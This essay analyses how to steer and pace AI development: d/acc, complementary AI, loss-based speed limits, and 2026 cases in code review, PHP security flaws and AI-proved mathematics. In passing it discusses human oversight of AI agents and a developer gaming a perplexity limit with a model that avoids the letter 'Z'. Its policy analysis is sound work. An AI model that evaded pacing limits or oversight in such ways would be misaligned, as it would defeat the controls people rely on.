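Buterin sees solar power as a reason to think that people can steer technology. *My techno-optimism* denies that better solar panels were "a preordained part of the energy tech tree" and attributes them to decades of deliberate work by engineers, companies and governments. Buterin calls his own programme *d/acc*, short for defensive acceleration, and the "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. Its supporters want to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, without giving more power to a central authority. Buterin believes that open and democratic societies do best when defence is easy, and that people tend to end up under the control of whoever can protect them when attack is easy.

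*d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) illustrates the idea with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Sewer monitors caught two earlier outbreaks. This time, buildings filter their air and pocket devices detect the virus from a single breath. Sixty percent of people put on a mask when their device beeps and stay at home when they test positive, which is enough to make the disease die out without a lockdown. The other main areas of d/acc are computer security, protecting physical infrastructure, and tools that help people judge what is true.

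The update also responds to the criticism Buterin found most convincing. If AI as capable as people is three years away and superintelligence another three, there isn't time to build all these defences, so someone must also slow the dangerous technology. Buterin prefers to start with legal liability. Users would pay for the damage their AI systems do, which should steer them away from agents that act alone and towards tools that keep checking what the user wants. Since many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, the companies that develop and offer the systems would be liable too. Buterin would also consider making owners liable if an AI system hacks their equipment and uses it to do serious harm, to give everyone a reason to secure their computers and laboratories.

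In terms of directed technical change, liability enlarges the market for defences by making insecurity more expensive. Liability works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. A company worth $10 billion that risks causing $1 trillion of damage can lose at most 1 percent of that amount.

If liability were not enough, Buterin would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week. The approval would cover all the chips or none, so no government could quietly exempt its own military. He calls both measures stopgaps, because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what only a supercomputer can do today.

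When the programme first appeared, Nielsen complained that it didn't explain how to make safety profitable. The makers of Covid vaccines kept almost none of the value they created, and Nielsen thinks the world would have been better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. Liability is part of an answer, and *d/acc* also proposes new ways to fund work that benefits everyone but has no natural customers. In one, jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Competing AI models then extend these judgements to thousands of other projects, and the models that agree best with the jurors get the most weight in the final result. Earlier methods turned into popularity contests, and it is too early to say whether this one will do better.

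Another of Nielsen's objections remains, which is that there may be "recipes for ruin", technologies that are cheap and easy to make and could destroy civilisation. If no defence against such a recipe is possible, developing defences faster doesn't help, and the only safe course may be not to discover the recipe.

### AI that complements workers

In *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI*, Acemoglu (2026) welcomes Pope Leo XIV's warning that AI threatens human dignity but thinks the Pope should have challenged what the industry is trying to build. Most AI companies aim to copy human abilities and automate human tasks. Acemoglu would rather they built systems that do what people cannot, to help an electrician diagnose a problem or a teacher adapt lessons to each pupil.

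His first argument is about productivity. People learn from a few examples and by trial and error, while AI systems learn from huge amounts of data and are good at finding patterns. He argues that because of these differences, people and AI will achieve more by working together than by having AI imitate people, just as the basketball player Michael Jordan did more for the Chicago Bulls by playing alongside his teammates than he would have by copying them. His second argument is about who gains. Four decades of digital automation have concentrated income at the top and removed many middle-skill jobs, while productivity growth has been disappointing. He adds that for billions of people in poorer countries, a decent job is the only reliable way out of poverty.

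Part of the first argument is now out of date. In June 2026 Acemoglu wrote that AI models "have yet to demonstrate genuine creativity". In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a famous problem about waves unsolved since 1991, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Acemoglu also wrote that AI has little capacity to learn by trial and error except where the rewards are clear. But in *TasteVal*, also from October 2026, Jaffe and Sherburn gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed experiments, drew conclusions from them, and used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem. These results have less effect on Acemoglu's point that AI systems lack experience of the physical world.

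Complementarity can still raise productivity, but less dependably. If a nurse and an AI system together catch 95 of 100 serious illnesses and the system alone catches 90, a hospital has a good medical reason to keep the nurse involved. If the system alone catches 96, the hospital needs a different reason, such as accountability or what patients want. The basketball comparison also fails if one player can play every position and the coach can copy that player.

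The argument about who gains doesn't depend on AI's limits. If anything, it becomes stronger as AI improves, because owners can then replace more workers. Defenders of automation reply that governments could tax the gains and share them. Acemoglu answers that such redistribution has a poor record. Better AI does not refute this, because it is a claim about politics. He wants stronger competition law and public investment in AI that helps workers.

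Drago thinks a market could help, because people will pay for tools that keep them employable. But they need money to buy those tools. If automation takes many people's wages first, companies will have less reason to build tools for them. So the order of development matters here too, and a push towards tools for workers would achieve more if it came early.

### Whether the danger can be removed

Barnett objects that both programmes try to separate AI's dangers from its benefits. General-purpose AI agents worry people because they could plan, invent and act across the whole economy, but the same abilities would make them useful. He thinks developers therefore cannot remove the danger without removing much of the benefit.

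One alternative is to advance narrow tools, such as AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and to develop general agents more slowly. Barnett expects AlphaFold to do much less for human health than agents that can replace workers in many jobs. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners depended on other industries, including large plants for liquefying helium. He thinks better medical AI alone will likewise not cure cancer or reverse ageing. He and his coauthors make a similar argument about tools for workers. A cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, while a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

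These are good reasons to expect general agents to be worth more than narrow tools. Narrow tools can still be developed without general agents, since AlphaFold already exists and is useful, but people would then miss some of the benefits of general agents. They would lose less if narrow tools came first and general agents followed when they were safer, because they would miss those benefits for a few years rather than forever.

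Past safeguards also give Barnett's objection mixed support. Engineers removed most of the sulphur from coal smoke without giving up the electricity, and aircraft became far safer without becoming slower. In both cases the harm was a by-product or a fault. A bomb is different because the explosive power its owner wants is also what makes it dangerous to others. AI has dangers of both kinds. An agent that misunderstands an instruction and deletes a company's records has a fault, and fixing it makes the agent more useful. But the ability to find weaknesses in a computer system is useful both to an owner who wants to repair them and to a thief.

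For dangers of the second kind, steering has to change the circumstances around the ability, such as who gets it first and how well other people have protected themselves. Buterin's defences, such as air filters and secure software, do this. They don't require anyone to build a harmless superintelligence, and most would be worth having even if AI turned out to be safe.

Competition makes it harder to change the direction of technology. Barnett and his coauthors expect any country that refuses advanced AI to fall far behind, and Buterin agrees that slowing down is unstable when others can cheat. But they interpret the history of nuclear weapons differently. Barnett's group stresses that many countries built them, while Buterin counts the limits on their spread as a success so far. Both descriptions are accurate. Governments failed to prevent the bomb, but most countries still don't have one,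 which matters a lot for such a dangerous technology.

### Who does the steering

Nielsen's warning that technological remedies shift power to technical experts applies to both programmes for AI. Supporters and opponents of faster AI are often confident that they can shape technology, while many other people experience it as something that happens to them. A society could direct technology very successfully and still give most of its members no say in the direction.

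Buterin hopes that open-source software, which anyone may inspect and change, will prevent this. Nielsen doubts it. Nielsen can in principle rewrite an open-source web browser, but in practice has to accept the one its makers provide, and most people have far less technical skill. AI might return some control over software to users by letting them describe the changes they want in ordinary words. Nielsen expects it to return only a little, because describing exactly what you want is also a difficult skill, as film directors know.

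The problem is worse for some ways of steering technology than for others. When Congress limited sulphur, voters and politicians could argue about how much pollution to allow without knowing how a scrubber works, and leave the engineering to engineers. They can't yet do the same for AI, because only specialists can tell which abilities a new system has, and many of those specialists work for the companies that build it.

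## Judging AI development by direction and context

People outside the AI companies mostly follow AI through scores on standard tests, the amount of computing used to train models, and the release dates of new models. These measures show that AI is advancing, but not where the advance leads.

### What the usual numbers leave out

A model's score on a professional exam is weak evidence of how well it would serve a client. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of GPT-4, which reportedly scored among the top 10 percent of people taking the American bar exam. The exam stresses knowledge of the law over practical skills that are much harder to test. Models have improved enormously since then, but exam scores still have this limitation. An index that averages many tests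 also doesn't show what a model has improved at, since the model can gain the same number of points by getting better at chemistry or at breaking into computers.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measures an input to AI development. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in what models can do. He writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were more capable than any earlier model. A regulator who watched only for larger training runs would have missed those models.

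A model's release date reflects a commercial decision. A company may use a model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a fourth measure that companies usually keep secret. Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/4, its loss on that word is ln 4, or about 1.39. If it gives a probability of 1/2, the loss is about 0.69. Averaged over *N* words,

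loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(correct word), and perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of four means the model is about as unsure as someone choosing among four equally likely words. Pachocki's data covered 13 OpenAI models, tested on the company's own program code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling 2 percent a year to falling 14 percent a year. The second rate covers only about nine months, so a few unusual models could change it a lot.

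Pachocki proposed using loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits. Companies would agree not to cross each limit until they had reached some milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI. Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and calling loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. For example, Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, with much of the difference coming from reinforcement learning.

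Lorica also reports Anthropic's concern about how companies would respond. If they could not lower their loss any further, they would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, or to use the wait to find better training methods. In the vector model, limiting one coordinate changes the vector's direction as well as reducing its length.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover want AI development to slow down, and they think a limit on pre-training perplexity would be better than nothing (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). But they point out that a developer could cheat, for example by building a highly capable model that never uses the letter "Z". The model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would pass as a weak one.

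Other measures come closer to showing direction. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking the share of AI research done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The first two are most informative together. If AI does twice as much of the research but people can check no more of its actions than before, the company is moving in a different direction than if both had doubled, even if its models score the same on every test.

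Outsiders still have trouble checking such figures. The research group METR examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, and the news agency AP (2026) summarised the finding as development moving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. The reason is respectable, but the removal means the public has to take much of the conclusion on trust.

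### Invention, application and spread

Even a perfect measure of what models can do would not show what people do with them. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the rise of a technology into *invention*, *innovation* and *diffusion*. In an example from Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars review one another's work, building a better language model is invention, turning it into a tool for legal research is innovation, and getting law firms everywhere to adopt the tool is diffusion.

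The stages can move at very different speeds. Factory owners had to reorganise their buildings and their work before they got much out of electricity. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan gives each stage its own measure, from benchmarks for inventions to economic statistics for the institutional changes that come last. The slides cite an early estimate that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. That is a quarter of the share of hours, which amounts to assuming that AI makes an hour of assisted work 25 percent more productive. A much better model would raise the total only modestly if people still used it for so few hours.

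In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which restates their argument, Narayanan and Kapoor say that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. They conclude that because many steps separate a new capability from its effects, people have many chances to intervene, and "we don't have to fret as much" about how fast capabilities develop. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so an impressive new model doesn't refute their view.

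This usefully corrects anyone who reads a benchmark chart as an economic forecast. But it depends on the later stages being slow, and for some uses they aren't. A company that builds AI can apply a new model to its own research as soon as the model works, without finding customers or changing any laws. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere near AI that improves itself, but Anthropic now writes that its systems have begun to automate more of their own development. Criminals can also adopt a new tool without the approvals that slow a hospital. If harmful uses spread faster than useful ones, the delay between invention and effect protects us much less than it seems to.

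Three cases from 2026 show this in practice. The judgment in each depends on what grew, by what standard the growth was good, what setting it arrived in, and what faster progress would have changed.

### Software

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 a month to 44.3.

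Some of that increase may have had causes other than AI, because part of it occurred among users and non-users at the same time. When He et al. compared each developer with coworkers in the same month, they attributed a gain of about 1.5 times to AI. The heaviest users gained far more, and light users gained nothing. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes they had to undo did not increase.

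By the company's own standard, this was a success. But developers were proposing changes much faster than colleagues could read them. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. Because the total also grew, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

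Whether this is dangerous depends on how good the AI reviewers are, which the study did not measure. The steady rate of reversals suggests that obvious faults did not become more common, but it would not reveal unnoticed security holes or code that will be hard to change in three years. The company was also an unusually good setting for AI because it had many new projects and no limit on spending for AI tools. In code from before 2022, the gain was only about 12 percent, too small to distinguish from chance.

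People who use software judge it by a different standard than the company that makes it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Those who adopted every kind of AI tool made 180 percent more commits (recorded changes to code), worked on 50 percent more projects and released 30 percent more software. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase.

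The 180 percent rise in commits and the 30 percent rise in releases are not quite comparable. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the most independent AI agents, because those agents cannot release software themselves. Without those agents, commits still rose by 140 percent, so most of the gap remains. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where AI may help most.

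Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by treating code and human effort as complements. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human work of reviewing, testing and launching it. A simplified version of their model shows what this implies. If *C* is the amount of code, *H* is the human effort that follows, and the two have equal weight, then

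output = (½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Code and human effort both start at 1, so output is also 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21 percent. Multiplying the code by ten raises it by 26 percent, and even an unlimited supply would not raise it above that. Doubling both doubles output. The equal weights are only for illustration, but any weights would limit the gain from adding code alone.

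Faster code-writing alone would therefore have added little to what people could use, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, it would have lengthened the queue for review. Faster testing and review would have helped more, whether people or better AI did the work. Better models may soon test and review code too, which is a fair argument for speed, and Demirer expects AI to remove some of the bottlenecks. That would change which abilities grow, but it would be an improvement only if the new reviewers caught the faults that people used to catch.

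### Security

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that let an attacker take control of a server without a password. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the security company Calif found the first flaw in August with the help of an OpenAI model, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. A team at Google found the flaws independently a few weeks later, using Google and OpenAI models.

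*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers noticed several worrying bugs in PHP in 2024, but that nobody fixed them because nobody could exploit them. The bugs had been there for more than a decade. Calif then used AI to work out how to exploit them. Although nothing in PHP had changed between 2024 and 2026, this made old and apparently harmless bugs dangerous. It also alerted the people who could repair them.

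The maintainers quietly gave fixes to the biggest web hosts before publishing them on 21 October. The flaws mostly stayed secret until then, though Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October and reports large-scale attempts soon after the fixes came out. But Whittaker, writing on 30 October, had seen no wave of mass break-ins. He thinks people were partly lucky, because these flaws were hard to exploit. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. We can't tell from the lack of a disaster, since the emergency measures may have prevented one.

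OpenAI used the episode to defend moving quickly. It describes a "Defender's Window" in which advanced AI lets defenders find the most serious flaws before criminals do. It has also committed $1 billion in subsidised access for defenders who lack money. The reasoning is sound for flaws that already exist, because they will stay in the code until someone finds them. The second discovery, within weeks of the first, suggests that this flaw would not have stayed hidden for long.

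But defenders have to work to keep the window open. Calif said that it had used only models anyone could buy, with no special tools, and that its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the model. A skilled attacker could have done the same. Suppose defenders find a flaw today, take two months to write a fix, and need another month to install it. If attackers would find the flaw in four months, the servers are patched a month before then. If better models let attackers find it in two months, the servers are exposed for a month. The same models can close that gap if they help the maintainers write the fix in one month.

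In some places, finding flaws has sped up more than fixing them. Whittaker reports that the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, is receiving more bug reports while its number of contributors stays about the same. Large companies are coping better. Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in early November that big suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that AI was helping people to find and fix them "faster than ever". But he also warned that attackers could now exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a scale once unimaginable (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

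Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new. Attackers were combining security-testing tools with cheap open models, or with commercial models they could use through access bought from illegal resellers. AI made attackers faster and more persistent, which left organisations that had neglected basic precautions with less room for error.

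By the standard of keeping people's systems safe, faster progress in finding flaws was good for an organisation that installs updates within days and bad for one that takes a year. A general increase in speed would have widened the difference between them. More money for maintainers and quicker installation of fixes would have helped both. There may also be a lasting gain, because old code contains a limited number of serious flaws and each repair permanently removes one. But programmers keep adding new code, and the software company's experience suggests that fewer people are reading it.

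### Mathematics

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades. On 26 October OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Michael Douglas, David Gross and three other outside experts accepted the proof in November, but objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it. In the same month, the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers, was proved with AI. OpenAI also proved that the number of steps needed to multiply two very large *n*-by-*n* matrices grows as n^2.25. Andreas Maier notes in an article on the result that many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

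The setting was better in formal mathematics than in either of the other cases. A program such as Lean can check a formal proof line by line, so an AI system that produces ten times as many proofs need not produce ten times as many undetected errors. A false theorem also does little harm if someone catches it a week later. Software companies and their customers have no comparable way to check that a program does what they need.

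A checked proof shows that a theorem is true, but mathematicians also want to understand why it is true and to have people who can ask the next question. In October three researchers at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 percent said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so the survey doesn't capture their reaction to the best-known proofs.

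The survey records what young mathematicians expect, and some may still decide to stay. But a society that wants to understand its mathematics has reason to worry when the people training to do so plan to leave, though someone who cares only about how many true theorems people possess might not mind if machines did all the work. Those who leave may also be hard to replace. A doctorate often takes five years or more, while a new generation of models arrives every few months, so students have little chance to adapt their training.

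Faster progress would have given mathematicians the theorems a little sooner. That has some value, especially to people who have spent their lives on a problem. But most theorems do not save lives the way a vaccine does, and even one that sounds practical may take years to become useful. Earlier record-breaking methods for multiplying matrices, for example, were faster only for matrices far larger than any people compute with. Explaining the proofs and connecting them to what people already know is probably the most useful work to speed up now. AI systems could help with that too, much as Acemoglu wants them to help electricians and teachers.

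### What the public and its leaders want

In a poll that AP-NORC published on 8 October 2026, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said that AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. This is strong evidence that many people are uneasy, but the question was only about speed, and people can give the same answer for different reasons. Some may fear for their jobs, some may fear a catastrophe, and others may dislike what AI companies have built so far. A slower pace would give people worried about their jobs more time to retrain, but it would not help those who dislike the products if companies went on to build the same ones.

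Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, dated 15 May 2026, opens with a choice between building "a new Tower of Babel" and building "the city". The choice concerns what people build and for whom. The letter describes AI as a valuable tool that requires vigilance, and it discusses truth, work, freedom and weapons under the Catholic principles of human dignity and the common good. A reader who does not share the Pope's faith can accept much of this standard.

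Leo has also spoken about the pace of AI development. *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’* (Wysocki, 2026) points out that he had been talking about a pause long before a public argument over one broke out in September. His views on pace and direction fit together if a pause gives people time to decide what they want to build; otherwise, it would only postpone that decision.

In a statement on 30 November, headed "We need to draw a line in the sand", the office of Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. He wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to agree on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Such an agreement would set a condition on AI development rather than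 a speed, so a government could sign it and still want faster progress on AI in hospitals. It is hard to say what counts as control. At the software company, a person could in principle have stopped any change to the code, but nobody looked at about a third of the changes.

OpenAI's defence of speed is compatible with much of this. The company wants defenders to get strong AI early, and its chief scientist has proposed limits on the models until people can monitor them better. Kaplan also supports cooperation on pacing, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to coordinate on it. These companies gain from being trusted and from having their rivals held back, so their support for limits does not prove that the limits are wise. But by late 2026 the leading developers and their critics disagreed more about which parts of the work should wait for other parts than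 about whether to go faster or slower overall.

### Questions an assessment has to answer

Someone who wants to judge a particular development in AI by its direction and context needs answers to at least six questions:

1. Which ability grew, and what has to keep up with it? A count of pull requests means little without a count of those that somebody competent reviewed.
2. By whose standard is the growth good, and who bears the costs? The company, its customers and the public may each measure something different.
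3. Has anyone applied the invention yet, and how far has it spread? A benchmark answers none of this.
4. Who else can use it, and how soon? Calif's models were on sale to everyone.
5. How quickly would a mistake show, and could people undo it? A proof checker may take minutes to find an error, while a hidden flaw in PHP survived for more than ten years.
6. Which part of the process would a push actually speed up? Money for "AI" in general will tend to go where the profits are already highest.

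The answers to these questions may conflict. A hospital might find that an AI system catches more cancers and that patients and doctors welcome it, but that it could also leak private records. The questions provide no way to weigh those benefits against the risk, but answering them can show the hospital that better security for the records would remove much of the conflict. The questions are less useful for a general-purpose model with thousands of uses, since nobody can answer them for every use in advance. In that case, an assessor can start with the uses that would do the most damage and the safeguards they would need.

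### Where going faster is still better

This way of judging often favours speed, most clearly when safeguards lag behind. PHP's maintainers need to fix flaws faster, software companies need to review code faster, and researchers need better ways to monitor AI agents. Hardly anyone on either side of the argument about AI would object to these.

Speed is also good when a tool is already known to work and only its adoption is slow. If a system for reading medical scans has worked well in fifty hospitals, patients at a fifty-first with similar staff and equipment gain nothing from a delay. Installing the existing system would help them much more than inventing a better model.

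A third case is a race that will happen anyway. If attackers will be able to find a flaw next year whatever defenders do, defenders should look for it now. This argument is easy to abuse, because a developer can describe almost any new capability as something a rival would build soon. It is convincing when there is evidence that others are close and defenders have the staff to act on what they find. There was evidence that others were close when Google's team found the PHP flaws within weeks of Calif.

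Delaying a cure means that people die who could have been saved, and in Bostrom's models, preventing those deaths can justify accepting considerable risk. This argument supports speeding up medical research directly where doing so wouldn't also speed up the dangerous abilities of general AI. People still disagree about how far medical research can be separated from those abilities.

Even the proposed limits on new models give people who want advanced AI soon a reason to speed up research on monitoring. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies could cross a limit once they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Suppose the present research teams would take 24 months to reach that point and larger teams would take 15. An investor impatient for the next generation of models could then get it nine months sooner by paying for the larger teams.
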